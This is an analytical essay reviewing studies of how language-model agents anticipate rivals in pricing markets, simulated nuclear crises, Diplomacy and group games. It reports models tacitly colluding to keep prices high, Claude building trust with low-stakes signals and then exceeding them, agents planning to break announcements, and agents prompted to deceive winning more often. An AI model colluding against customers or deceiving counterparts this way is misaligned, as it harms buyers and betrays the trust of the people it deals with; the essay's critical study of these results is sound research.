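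The threat is also credible. Once the rival charges £20, a shop that charges more sells nothing and one that charges less loses money, so matching the price is a best response. The shops don't need to communicate. Each keeps its price at £30 because it expects a cut to start a price war, so no war happens. Economists call prices above the competitive level *supracompetitive*, and call sustaining them without an agreement *tacit collusion*.

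More sellers make this harder. If ten shops share the same customers at £30, each makes £100 a week, but a shop that cuts its price to £29 makes £900 that week. The threat of a permanent price war then deters the cut only if δ is at least 8/9.

### Language models that set prices

Pricing programs learned to keep prices high before language models did. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes 2020 work by Calvano and colleagues in which programs trained by Q-learning, a form of trial and error, reached prices above the competitive level when they competed repeatedly. Such a program can learn to avoid a price war from the results of cutting its price during training, so it doesn't need to foresee one.

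A language model could behave the same way without any such experience, because it has read about price wars. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024, revised August 2026) had language models set prices in simulated markets with a few sellers, to test whether they would collude when nobody had instructed or intended them to. The models colluded, and their prices and profits quickly rose above the competitive level. The researchers found similar effects in auctions.

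Using new methods for analysing the models' behaviour, Fish and colleagues also found that concern about price wars contributed to the high prices. This ties the result to foresight, since concern about a price war involves predicting how a rival would respond to a price cut. But high prices can also have other causes. A cautious agent may leave a profitable price alone without thinking about its rival. Kang points to research by Brown and MacKay in which pricing technology that reacts quickly to rivals raised prices even in a competitive equilibrium.

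Fish and colleagues also found that seemingly innocuous phrases in the prompt substantially changed how far prices rose. These phrases should have had little effect if the agents were calculating the cost of a price war from the market. The wording may instead change how much an agent considers its rival's response, or how far ahead it looks. Either way, a business could end up with a colluding agent because of a phrase that nobody chose for that purpose, and a regulator looking for an agreement between the sellers would find none.

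Later work has mostly extended the finding to other kinds of market. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) examines *market division*, in which rival firms leave particular products to one another instead of keeping a common price high. Its firms choose how much of several goods to produce, and total supply determines each good's price. Retaliation can also support this arrangement, because a firm that enters its rival's market gives the rival a reason to enter that firm's market in return. According to Kang, other market experiments have also found collusive outcomes that depend on how prompts are worded and whether the agents can communicate.

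Experiments on the prisoner's dilemma suggest how sellers might behave if they all used language models. In one of Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments, the only other players were a program that modelled its opponents and one that moved at random. Gemini, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku each cooperated more than 92 per cent of the time. Most of the models that Georgousis and colleagues tested cooperated in every round against copies of themselves. Two sellers that cooperated this readily would keep prices high for their customers, though researchers usually treat cooperation in these games as good news.

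### Who pays for accurate foresight

In the kettle example, foresight is worth £500 a week to each shop and costs the buyers £1,000. Two short-sighted agents would undercut each other until the price fell to around £20. A developer who made an agent better at anticipating its rival's response would therefore make it more useful to the shop and more harmful to the customers, without changing its goal. Tewolde and colleagues similarly warn of their own results that methods that help agents cooperate can also help them collude against everyone else.

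Inaccurate foresight can harm buyers in the same way. Suppose each shop's agent believes any price cut will start a long price war, but both shops would respond mildly. Neither agent cuts its price, so neither discovers its mistake, like the overcautious policy maker that Fudenberg and Levine describe. Buyers pay £30 whether or not the fear is justified, so high prices alone cannot show that the agents predict each other well.

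Researchers could separate these possibilities by changing only how the rival can retaliate. For example, they could tell the agent that the rival cannot change prices for the next three months, so a price cut could not start an immediate price war. An agent that had kept its price high for fear of a price war should then cut it at once, while one that was merely cautious, or that tended to copy its rival's price, would probably leave it unchanged. To test whether the fear was accurate, researchers could have the agent forecast the rival's response to a cut, then make the cut and compare the forecast with the actual response.

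## Whether models judge correctly what threats will do

Fear of a price war can deter a shop even when nobody has threatened it. In a military or diplomatic crisis, the side that wants to deter an attack usually has to create that fear itself, so it must judge how the opponent will interpret its words and actions. According to the research summarised in CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, states deter one another by bargaining with threats and commitments, and restraint is harder to achieve when each side knows less about the other's strength and resolve.

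### What a threat has to change

Suppose an opponent would gain *g* by attacking and lose *c* if punished. The opponent expects to be punished with probability *q* if it attacks and *r* if it holds back. Attacking is then worth *g* − *qc* on average and holding back is worth −*rc*, so the threat works only if (*q* − *r*)*c* is greater than *g*. In the encroachment game, A gains 4 if B accepts and loses 10 from retaliation, so the threat works only if *q* exceeds *r* by more than 0.4.

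To judge whether a threat will work, the threatener has to estimate what the opponent values (*g* and *c*) and believes (*q* and *r*). The threatener's real intentions matter only as far as they affect those beliefs. Schelling's trip wires and pledges of honour are ways of raising *q*.

The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that such steps can backfire because leaders misread each other's intentions, which can make hostility spiral from harmless beginnings. For example, moving missiles to the border might raise *q* from 0.5 to 0.9. But if the move also makes the opponent fear being attacked whatever it does, *r* might rise from 0 to 0.6. The difference *q* − *r* then falls from 0.5 to 0.3, and the opponent attacks when it would previously have held back.

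### Nuclear crises between three models

The most detailed evidence on how language models use threats comes from Payne's *AI Arms and Influence*. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha had more warheads and better technology, and State Beta had a much larger army. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

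Each turn, the model first assessed the situation, its opponent and its own abilities. It then forecast the opponent's next action. Finally, it chose a public signal of its intentions and a private action, which didn't have to match the signal. Both sides moved at the same time.

The 30 possible actions formed an *escalation ladder*, an idea that comes from the strategist Herman Kahn. The models saw only descriptions of the actions, and Payne used numbers to analyse them. These are some of the rungs:

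| Action | Value |
|---|---|
| Complete surrender | −95 |
| Return to the start line | 0 |
| Limited military probing | 50 |
| Maximum conventional effort | 100 |
| Nuclear signalling (announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration) | 125 |
| Nuclear threat against the opponent's forces | 350 |
| Limited nuclear use | 450 |
| Strategic nuclear threat against cities | 850 |
| Strategic nuclear war | 1000 |

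The side that chose the higher rung gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, with some adjustments for nuclear weapons. A lead of 5 points won the game outright. Claude won eight of its twelve games against the other models, GPT-5.2 won six and Gemini won four.

### How well the models forecast each other

The table summarises about 650 forecasts. A positive bias means that opponents escalated further than the model expected.

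| Model | Average error | Bias | Within 50 points | Too low by 200 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | −6 | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | +43 | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | −55 | 51% | 8% |

GPT-5.2 tended to underestimate how aggressive its opponents would be, and Gemini tended to overestimate it. Claude's overestimates and underestimates nearly cancelled out. But when Claude and Gemini did underestimate an opponent, they were off by an average of 172 and 179 points, compared with 135 for GPT-5.2.

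The uneven scale makes these figures hard to interpret. A model that forecasts a few border incursions (50) is within 50 points even if the opponent launches all-out conventional war (100). Near the top of the scale, a forecast that is off by one step can miss by 150 points.

The averages also depend on which opponents a model faced. GPT-5.2's game against itself lasted 40 turns, and neither side went above 125. That game supplied about 80 of GPT-5.2's roughly 280 forecasts, and they should have been among the easiest. Payne does not compare the models with a simple rule, such as predicting that the opponent will repeat its last action, so it is unclear how much the models' reasoning about opponents improved their forecasts.

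More importantly for deterrence, each model predicted only what its opponent would do in the current turn. Both sides moved at once, so the opponent's action could not depend on the model's action that turn. Payne never asked the models to predict what the opponent would do next turn with and without a threat, so a low average error doesn't show that a model judged threats well.

### Signals that arrived too late to deceive

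Claude's actions were within 50 points of its signals 72 per cent of the time, GPT-5.2's 75 per cent and Gemini's 50 per cent. Payne writes that Gemini exceeded its signals at every level, but overall it fell short of them slightly more often than it exceeded them.

Claude matched its signals in 84 per cent of actions below level 200, but exceeded them in 70 per cent of actions between 200 and 500 and in 60 per cent of those above 500. Payne reads this as a strategy of building trust when little was at stake and exploiting it later. Opponents rated Claude's signals highly credible 51 per cent and not credible 8 per cent of the time. In Payne's view, the opponents failed to adapt, even though they could see Claude's last five signals and actions each turn.

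GPT-5.2 did notice the pattern. In one game it wrote that Claude would "jump rungs when it suits them". In another it attributed the same behaviour to "poor self-calibration", as if Claude had meant to do what it announced but misjudged. Payne calls this projection, because GPT-5.2 usually kept to its own signals and seems to have assumed its opponent was trying to do the same.

But these signals may not count as deception, because Payne's paper is inconsistent about when the models saw them. One part describes the signals as a way to communicate within a turn, while the appendix states that neither side saw the other's signal until the next turn, when it also saw the action. If the appendix is right, no model had to decide whether to believe a signal about the current turn. Opponents could still have learned that Claude escalated sharply once a crisis turned nuclear, but they seem to have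 been slow to do so.

Payne also exaggerates the pattern by grouping turns according to Claude's action rather than its signal. If Claude signalled 175 and then acted at 850, the turn went into the high group, so that group was bound to contain many turns in which Claude exceeded its signal. Payne does not report how often Claude went further after a given signal, which is what an opponent would want to know.

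### How often opponents backed down

Opponents usually did not de-escalate after nuclear threats or strikes. Payne counted 268 actions rated 125 or above that were followed by another turn, and opponents de-escalated after 25 per cent of them. They de-escalated after 18 per cent of actions rated 450 or above, in which models used nuclear weapons or threatened cities.

An appendix table gives 4 cases out of 28, or 14 per cent. This differs from the 25 per cent because most of the 268 actions behind that figure were announcements, deployments and other steps short of nuclear use. But the 18 and 14 per cent figures both describe actions at 450 or above, and Payne doesn't explain why they differ. A single case could account for the difference, since 5 out of 28 would be 18 per cent. The table may also count only one action per model per game. It lists 12 actions for Claude, 9 for Gemini and 7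 for GPT-5.2, and Payne's other figures imply that these models crossed the nuclear-use threshold in 12, 11 and 9 of their appearances.

Later accounts give the 25 per cent figure a different meaning. The essay *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026) uses it for how often opponents de-escalated after a model used tactical nuclear weapons, and Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* does the same. The paper's own figures for actual nuclear use are lower.

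Spoken threats did no better. Payne found 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do X, I will do Y", and opponents de-escalated on the next turn after 27 per cent of them. GPT-5.2 made 241 of these threats and often failed to carry them out, while Claude made 34 and usually did carry them out. Yet opponents de-escalated after 27 per cent of GPT-5.2's threats and 29 per cent of Claude's. If credibility mattered as much as deterrence theory suggests, Claude's threats should have worked much better.

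These rates are a poor measure of deterrence. Schelling distinguished deterrence from *compellence*, which means making an opponent stop or undo something it is already doing. Payne counted a threat as a failure if the opponent stayed at the same level. Suppose one side threatens to answer any nuclear strike in kind, and the other continues a conventional attack without using nuclear weapons. The threat may have deterred a nuclear strike, but Payne's method would count it as a failure.

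Judging whether threats helped also requires knowing how often opponents de-escalated after turns without a threat. If that figure were 15 per cent, a rate of 27 per cent after threats would suggest that threats helped, but if it were 40 per cent, threats probably made things worse. Even that comparison would be rough, because models are more likely to make threats in crises that are already escalating.

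A model may have judged its opponent correctly even if its threat failed. The higher action gained territory, so a nuclear strike could benefit the model even if it correctly expected a nuclear reply. Payne argues that the strikes worked by taking territory instead of frightening the opponent into retreat.

In a few of their statements, the models forecast what a threat would do. In one game, GPT-5.2 wrote that nuclear signalling would show resolve "without triggering immediate response", but Claude escalated at once. In another, Claude recognised that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for an attack and chose to de-escalate. When playing against itself, Claude described a dangerous spiral and then launched several nuclear strikes, because backing down would look weak. These examples show that models can reason about how an opponent will react, but Payne doesn't count how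 often such predictions were right.

### Why no model made a concession

No model chose any of the ladder's eight concessions, which ranged from symbolic gestures to complete surrender. The most conciliatory action a model took was returning to the start line, which models chose 45 times (6.9 per cent of their moves). Payne finds this alarming and suggests that training may have made models unable to give way, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

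However, the rules gave the models little reason to concede. A player that chose a lower rung than its opponent generally lost territory, which Payne describes as standing for any contest in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The main outcomes both sides had reason to avoid were the destruction of their forces and a mutual all-out nuclear attack. A settlement that left both sides better off was hard to reach because the game had no way to score it.

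The instructions pushed in the same direction. According to the instructions for the alliance scenario, backing down would make leaders look weak and drive allies to the other side. In another scenario, backing down would bring a declining power challenges around the world. When Claude refused to retreat because "every rival worldwide" would notice, it was mostly repeating its instructions. A model that understood these instructions would have been reluctant to concede even if it understood its opponent well.

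Another rule counted threats against cities as only 350-point threats until one side had used a nuclear weapon, and in full after that. Payne found that the few successful threats came from players that had already shown they would act. That fits Schelling's theory, but the rule partly built that result into the game. The rule also gave players a reason to use a nuclear weapon early, which may help explain why this happened in 95 per cent of games.

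### What changed when time was running out

GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models when the only deadline was the general limit of 40 turns. In scenarios with deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, it won six out of eight. Its opponents misjudged it badly in at least four of those games.

| Forecaster and scenario | Turn | Forecast | What GPT-5.2 chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, race for minerals | 15 of 15 | Major conventional attack (80) | Limited nuclear use (450) |
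| Claude, military standoff | 11 of 12 | Nuclear test as a warning (250) | Threat against cities (850) |
| Gemini, regime survival | 19 of 20 | Maximum conventional effort (100) | Several nuclear strikes (725) |
| Gemini, fear of a first strike | 5 of 15 | Nuclear threat (350) | Final nuclear warning (950) |

The race for minerals is the clearest case. Whoever held more territory after turn 15 would win everything, and GPT-5.2 was behind. Claude noted that its opponent had made the same conventional attack for five turns and had "no incentive to de-escalate or change tactics". But GPT-5.2 would probably have lost if it had repeated that attack. It reasoned that there was "no future turn to recover", used a nuclear weapon and won. Claude had extrapolated from earlier turns, when it could still retaliate. On the last turn it no longer could, as in the last round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

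In the standoff, Claude came closer to recognizing the danger. When it was nearly 4 points ahead, it wrote that GPT-5.2 seemed reluctant to use nuclear weapons, "but desperation may override those constraints", yet it still forecast a nuclear test. In the first-strike scenario, Gemini warned that GPT-5.2's habit of "crying wolf" could hide preparations for a real strike, but it forecast only a threat. Payne concludes that the models recognized the danger but left it out of their forecasts.

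That may be right, but the forecasts don't prove it, because Payne asked for only one predicted action, rated as high, medium or low confidence. A model that saw a 60 per cent chance of a conventional attack and a 40 per cent chance of a nuclear strike should have named the conventional attack while warning about the strike. Payne would have needed a probability for each outcome to find out whether models gave the danger enough weight. Payne also presents these cases because the forecasts failed, and does not report how accurate forecasts near deadlines were in general.

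The regime survival game also fits poorly with Payne's account of GPT-5.2 as a deceiver. Payne argues that GPT-5.2 had built a reputation for not following through and used it to surprise Gemini. But on the turn of the strike, GPT-5.2 signalled 725 and chose 725. Its quoted reasoning concerns the approaching deadline, its loss of territory and the need to match a nuclear attack it expected from Gemini. Gemini was forecasting a conventional move by GPT-5.2. The exchange looks more like one of Jervis's spirals than a planned deception.

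The scenario instructions may also explain GPT-5.2's change in behaviour. The first-strike game ended ten turns before its deadline. Its instructions said that whichever leader struck first would probably survive and that hesitating meant annihilation. In the terms used earlier, *r* was close to 1, so no threat of punishment could make waiting attractive. The regime survival instructions described defeat as the end of the nation and said that "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of higher stakes.

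Opponents revised their opinion of GPT-5.2 somewhat, rating its resolve highly credible 43 per cent of the time in games without deadlines and 67 per cent in games with them. So they could recognise a change after seeing it, even though they sometimes failed to predict it.

### Accidents that only made things worse

Payne also simulated accidents. Any action at 125 or above had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of rising by one to three rungs, and only the side that acted learned that the escalation was unintended. Accidents occurred on 46 turns, in 18 of the 21 games.

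*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that accidents could only raise the level of escalation and that Payne's totals count them as the models' own actions. Three games reached all-out nuclear war, two of them because of accidents. GPT-5.2 chose level 725 in one and 950 in the other, and an accident raised each to 1000. Payne reports this, but also writes that GPT-5.2 "proved willing to reach 1000", which the critique rightly rejects. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. Nuclear use occurred in 95 per cent of games, but the critique points out that no model used nuclear weapons or higher options in more than 11 per cent of its moves.

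Accidents probably don't explain GPT-5.2's tendency to expect too much restraint. If each of the 46 accidents raised an action by 150 points, together they would add only about 11 points to the average bias across 650 forecasts, compared with GPT-5.2's bias of 43 points. But a jump of two or three rungs could easily exceed 200 points, so accidents may account for a fair share of the largest underestimates.

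No model told its opponent that an escalation had been accidental, although the prompts included this as an option to consider. Models also tended to treat their opponents' accidents as deliberate. Payne regards this as the well-known human error of attributing others' actions to their character instead of their circumstances. But treating an escalation as deliberate was often a reasonable guess, because Claude frequently chose to escalate further than it had signaled. Opponents also could not have checked a claim that an attack was a mistake.

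### How much theory of mind the games show

Payne concludes that the models have a rich *theory of mind*, meaning that they reason well about what others believe and intend. Some of the evidence is impressive. After one accidental escalation, Claude observed that its opponent did not know it was an accident and might therefore see Claude's next, deliberate step as part of a plan. That requires tracking what the opponent knows and working out how it would interpret a new move.

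Other examples are weaker evidence than they seem, because the models' briefings contained similar descriptions. Payne quotes GPT-5.2 describing its opponent as given to "erratic, dramatic gestures" with "dangerously high risk tolerance", and presents such assessments as emerging from play. But Payne had assigned each leader a personality, and the briefing for Alpha already described Beta's leader as erratic, prone to dramatic escalation and dangerously tolerant of risk. Similarly, Gemini's remarks about its own "intuitive with bravado" style used a phrase from its briefing.

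Payne replies that each model played both leaders and behaved similarly in both roles. This is a good argument that the models differ from one another, but not that they worked out their opponents' characters from play. Payne also describes the models' assessments of their rivals as unprompted, but the first stage of every turn required the models to assess how well the opponent predicted their moves and judged their credibility.

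When asked, the models could describe an opponent's beliefs, often sensibly, but they had more trouble using those descriptions to predict a change in behaviour, especially near the end of a game. In one game, GPT-5.2 wrote that Claude probably saw its restraint as weakness, and then continued to show restraint. GPT-5.2 may have failed to use what it knew, or it may have preferred to avoid nuclear war even if that meant losing. Payne suggests that training on human preferences could have produced such a preference, though nobody outside OpenAI can check.

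### Whether other simulations agree

Each pair of models played only six games, spread over different scenarios, so luck could have affected many of these results. GPT-5.2 and Gemini played just one game without a deadline. Models can also answer the same nuclear question differently when asked again. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, to make single decisions, and repeated each prompt five times with the options in random order. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the prompts about escalation.

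Panda and Reddie (2026), two specialists in wargaming, argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that such games provide evidence about language models and not about people. Payne makes a similar distinction, but hopes to use models to explore human crises once researchers know where models and people differ. Panda and Reddie also suggest that models escalate because their training texts contain much more about threats and resolve than about restraint or accepting defeat. Governments add to the imbalance by exaggerating in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. This could explain the models' own behaviour, but it fits GPT-5.2's forecasts less well. A model that took such public statements at face value should have overestimated escalation, as Gemini did, but GPT-5.2 underestimated it.

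More concrete scenarios can produce different results. In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay describes hundreds of simulated runs of possible conflicts, including one between the United States and China over Taiwan. Sides tended to use nuclear weapons when they were about to lose a conventional campaign, and that use usually stayed limited. The most common endings were stalemates, pauses or hard bargaining. Keay notes that human exercises led to similar conclusions. But the model had been given material from past wargames and told to weigh escalation against restraint, so its agreement with the human exercises may come partly from the set-up.

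No one appears to have published a rerun of Payne's game with newer models. The closest experiment is a small one by two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*. Their AI players led two nuclear powers in a border dispute, wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, and set their own goals. The players carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. After one side received new tactical nuclear weapons, they again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. When League and Dawson instead told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

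This suggests that the goals in a game strongly affect whether models find a way out. A player that must win has more to gain by attacking, so a threat that would otherwise deter it may fail. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their game differed from Payne's both in its goals and in letting models write their own moves freely. They propose running one fixed version of a model a few hundred times while varying these two features separately.

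## Anticipating allies, rivals and third parties

Payne's simulated nuclear crises had only two players. Allies appeared in the instructions but never made a move. In many real disputes, other players watch and some join in, so an agent also has to forecast what they will do.

Suppose A gains 4 by attacking B if a third player, C, stays out, and loses 6 if C joins B. As with B's own retaliation in the encroachment game, attacking is worthwhile on average only if the chance that C joins is below 0.4. But A now needs information about C, and it may have none even if it understands B well. An agent that models only B in effect assumes that C will never join, so it attacks every time.

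C's choice may also depend on how much A stands to gain. If A is already the strongest player, the prospect of a large gain for A gives C more reason to join B before A becomes too strong to stop. Suppose A loses 6 if C joins, and C joins with probability 0.3 against an attack that would gain A 4, and 0.6 against a larger attack that would gain 8. The smaller attack is worth 1 on average and the larger one −0.4, but an agent that ignores C will choose the larger one.

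With a fourth player, D, A's best choice also depends on whether the bystanders act together. Suppose C and D would each join with a probability of 0.3, and A loses 6 if either does. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one joins is 1 − 0.7², or 0.51, and A loses 1.1 on average by attacking. If they have agreed to act together, the chance is only 0.3, and A gains 1 on average. A could therefore estimate each player's probability correctly and still choose wrongly because it misjudged whether they were coordinating.

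If each other player has two possible replies, A has two cases to consider with one other player, four with two and 64 with six. The attack also affects A's reputation. If A promised B peace and then attacked, D may refuse a deal with A years later, even though the attack did D no harm.

### Diplomacy

The main test of these abilities is the board game Diplomacy. Seven players each lead a European power and move armies and fleets around a map. A player wins by controlling a majority of the map's 34 supply centres. Each turn begins with private talks between pairs of players, whose promises are not binding. Then all the players submit their orders at the same time, one for each unit. Units can support each other's moves, even when they belong to different players. All units are equally strong, so taking a defended territory requires support, and players spend much of their time asking for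 it.

The seven players in Diplomacy form 21 pairs, and each pair can make plans in private. *DipLLM* (2025), which trains a language model for the version of the game without negotiation, reports that the number of possible choices in a turn can reach 10⁶⁴ or more. A player can't examine them all, so it has to predict which few are likely.

Meta's program Cicero did this in 2022 by joining a language model to a planner, as Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues explain in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*. The researchers trained the language model on messages from about 40,000 games between people. They also trained a model to imitate how people move, given the board and the conversation so far. The planner then adjusted those predictions by assuming that players lean towards moves that benefit them. In simplified form, it gave each possible action *a* a probability proportional to

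τ(*a*) × e^(*Q*(*a*)/λ)

Here τ(*a*) is the action's probability under the imitation model, *Q*(*a*) is its value to the player taking it, and λ sets how closely the prediction follows the imitation model.

Suppose a neighbour has promised not to attack, and the imitation model gives a 90 per cent chance that it will keep its word. Attacking would gain the neighbour 1 point more than keeping the promise. With λ at 5, the predicted chance of an attack rises only from 10 to 12 per cent, but with λ at 0.5 it rises to 45 per cent. Cicero therefore discounted a promise according to how much the other player would gain by breaking it, without needing to decide whether the message was a lie.

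Cicero also accounted for private talks between players. It predicted each player's moves using only its own conversation with that player, since nobody can react to a plan they haven't heard. The other players could coordinate in talks that Cicero couldn't see, so the planner sampled 1,000 combinations of their moves and gave more weight to moves that tend to go together. Cicero then chose a move that was close to a best response to all these predictions.

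In one example, Cicero plays France and offers England a truce. If England accepts, Cicero predicts an 85 per cent chance that the English fleet will withdraw, and it pulls back its own fleet. If England replies angrily, Cicero predicts about a 90 per cent chance of an attack and keeps its armies on the coast. If England agrees but also asks France to move its armies out of Kiel and Holland, Cicero pulls back its fleet but leaves the armies in place because moving them would leave it too exposed.

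Cicero played 40 games in an online league and averaged 25.8 per cent of the available score, compared with 12.4 per cent for its 82 human opponents. Those results show strong play, but the article does not report how often Cicero correctly predicted other players' moves. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran about two dozen further games between Cicero and people, and concluded that Cicero wins through strategy and is weak at deception and persuasion.

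Bakhtin and colleagues write that Cicero considered its messages only in terms of the current turn's moves and did not model how they might affect its relationships later in the game. Cicero was mostly honest because its designers had it base its messages on the moves it intended to make. An expert player, Zijlstra, says in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) that there was "a good strategic reason" for this. But the planner did not choose honesty by forecasting how a lie would hurt Cicero.

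### General language models in Diplomacy

In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) built software that lets language models play the full game of Diplomacy without special training. The model under test always played France, usually against six copies of a small open model called Devstral-Small.

For four models, the researchers had GPT-4o pick out France's promises and check them against its next orders. The average share of promises broken ranged from 35.2 per cent (Gemini 2.5 Flash) to 51.2 per cent (Kimi K2). The table shows the percentage broken for each type of promise.

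| Promise | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3 | Kimi K2 | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To stay neutral | 10.4 | 25.3 | 29.9 | 23.2 |
| Not to attack the other player | 18.9 | 34.1 | 49.3 | 28.7 |
| To join an attack | 59.8 | 62.3 | 61.6 | 78.1 |
| To support a unit | 65.8 | 74.4 | 71.8 | 76.0 |

The models break the promises that would restrict them most, and Duffy and colleagues suggest this shows that they understand strategic costs. A simpler explanation is that promises of support are harder to keep than promises of neutrality. A player can stay neutral by doing nothing, but to support a unit it must give the right order at the right time. GPT-4o counted a failure to act as a broken promise, and the game rejected 6 to 14 per cent of the models' orders as invalid. Many of the broken promises may therefore have been mistakes, so the rates are poor evidence of whether the models considered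 how the victim or anyone else would react.

After each round of talks in the study, every player rated the others on a scale from enemy to ally. For every model except Claude Opus 4, the ratings fell steeply as the model gained supply centres. This could be a coalition forming against the leader, but the paper is inconsistent about whose ratings fell. The main text describes the other players turning against the growing power, while a figure caption describes the growing power coming to see the others as enemies. Either way, the ratings don't show whether the leader expected the others to turn on it.

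OpenAI's o3 stayed on good terms with other players even as it grew. It outscored Kimi K2 by 3.1 points without talks but by only 0.65 with them, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Duffy and colleagues suspect that good relations made o3 reluctant to take territory from its allies. Such reluctance could come from foreseeing how its other allies would react to a betrayal, or from a tendency to keep its word.

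Alliances could also shift without any change on the board. In another experiment, Mistral Small played all the other powers, which considered Turkey an enemy, and Turkey had one round of talks to change their minds. Lies and sincere apologies won them over more often than reasoned argument did. This makes C's choice harder to forecast, because B can change it in a conversation that A never hears.

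None of these studies measures how well general language models predict one another's orders. Duffy and colleagues report scores, promises and ratings, and the *DipLLM* results measure winning. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, studied which negotiation styles are associated with success. Prediction accuracy would be easy to measure because all orders become public at the end of each turn. Researchers could ask each model for the probability that each neighbour will attack if the model keeps its promises this turn, and the probability if the model breaks them.

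### Private plans and public promises

Breaking a promise in front of everyone risks the trust of the whole group. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play six games for ten rounds each. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick. In each round, each agent first wrote a private plan stating what it would do and announce. The agents then made their announcements in turn, and finally each chose an action, which didn't have to match its announcement. Afterwards they all saw what everyone had announced and done. Each agent gave every other player a trust score from 1 to 5, and these scores appeared in its next planning prompt.

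Comparing an agent's plan, announcement and action shows whether it planned to break its word. If it plans one action, announces another and then carries out its plan, it planned the deviation. If its plan and announcement agree but its action differs, it changed course after the announcement. This method relies on the written plan being accurate, but the plan may not reflect how the model reached its choice.

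In the *diner's dilemma*, five diners split a bill equally. Whatever the others order, a diner gets 3.8 points more from the expensive dish than from the cheap one, but everyone gets 3 if all order cheap and only 2 if all order expensive. The table also covers a public goods game, a game in which one player must volunteer to prevent a loss for all, and a game in which the lowest effort by any player determines everyone's reward. All five agents in each group were the same model. The first figure is the percentage of announcements that agents broke, and the figure in brackets is the percentage of those breaks that were planned.

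| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma | 96.7 (100) | 26.7 (98) | 98.4 (100) |
| Public goods | 25.5 (92) | 19.8 (92) | 87.6 (95) |
| Volunteering | 29.2 (4) | 61.9 (44) | 65.7 (87) |
| Least effort | 15.3 (76) | 0 | 25.0 (75) |

Across all six games, the agents had planned about 79 per cent of their deviations from their announced moves. But breaking an announcement doesn't always betray the other players. In the diner's dilemma, Llama agents kept announcing the expensive dish and then ordering the cheap one, which harmed nobody and earned them almost 3 points each.

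Shi and colleagues did not ask the agents to predict what they would lose if their lies were discovered. The nearest evidence is how the agents' behaviour changed after the first round. In the diner's dilemma, Claude agents broke every announcement in the first round and only 6 per cent in the second. They seem to have learned that lying was a mistake, but they kept ordering the expensive dish and merely stopped saying they would order the cheap one. Their payoff stayed at about 2 throughout.

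In the public goods game, GPT-5.2 and Claude both broke nearly all their announcements at first and fewer than one in ten by the end. Claude's payoff rose from 5.00 to 6.07, so its agents were contributing more. GPT-5.2's payoff ended at 5.03, almost exactly what players get when nobody contributes, so its agents were now announcing that they would give nothing and then giving nothing.

The first-round lies do not show poor foresight either. The prompts in the paper's appendix explain the three stages of a round but do not mention later rounds, and an agent that expects to play only once has no reputation to protect. Later prompts refer to earlier interactions but still do not mention future ones. To test foresight, researchers would need to tell the agents how likely another round is and have them predict how the group would respond to a kept promise and to a broken one.

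A single Llama agent did badly in the diner's dilemma when grouped with other models. It averaged 0.82 points a round among four GPT-5.2 agents, which averaged 2.37, and 0.02 among four Claude agents, which averaged 2.62. Shi and colleagues argue that Llama treated announcements as commitments, while the other models treated them as *cheap talk*, meaning non-binding messages with no direct effect on payoffs.

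That explanation fits the games with GPT-5.2 better than those with Claude. Judging by the payoffs, the Claude agents always ordered the expensive dish, while Llama ordered the cheap one about half the time. But the Claude agents' deception rate was only 14 per cent, so Llama often chose the cheap dish after mostly truthful announcements. Its trust in the Claude agents even rose, from 2.1 in the first five rounds to 3.3 in the last five. Llama apparently recognised that they were honest, but didn't protect itself when they announced that they would order the expensive dish. Llama didn't lose in every mixed group, though. Two Llama agents playing with three GPT-5.2 agents earned 4.38 each, compared with about 1.5 for each GPT-5.2 agent.

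### Punishment by bystanders

Cheating one player puts an agent at risk from the others only if they find out and react. In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a four-player conquest game with non-binding deals, in which the only penalty for treachery is how other players react. Agents won 22.2 per cent of games normally and 12.3 per cent when they couldn't negotiate. Prompting an agent to deceive when necessary raised the share of its negotiations containing a deceptive message from 21.1 to 83.0 per cent, and it won 32.7 per cent of games.

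So any punishment the deceivers faced did not cancel out their gains. One likely reason is that talks were private and players saw only the actions they took or were the target of, so a third player often couldn't know that one player had cheated another. O'Neill and colleagues did not score the agents' predictions of one another, so the deceivers may have foreseen this outcome or just followed their instructions.

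Other experiments let bystanders see what happened. In *Outraged AI* (2025), a model watches one player divide 30 points with another, who has to accept the split. The model can then pay to punish the player who divided the points. The other two players are simulated, so the study tests how the bystander responds, not whether the player dividing the points anticipates that response.

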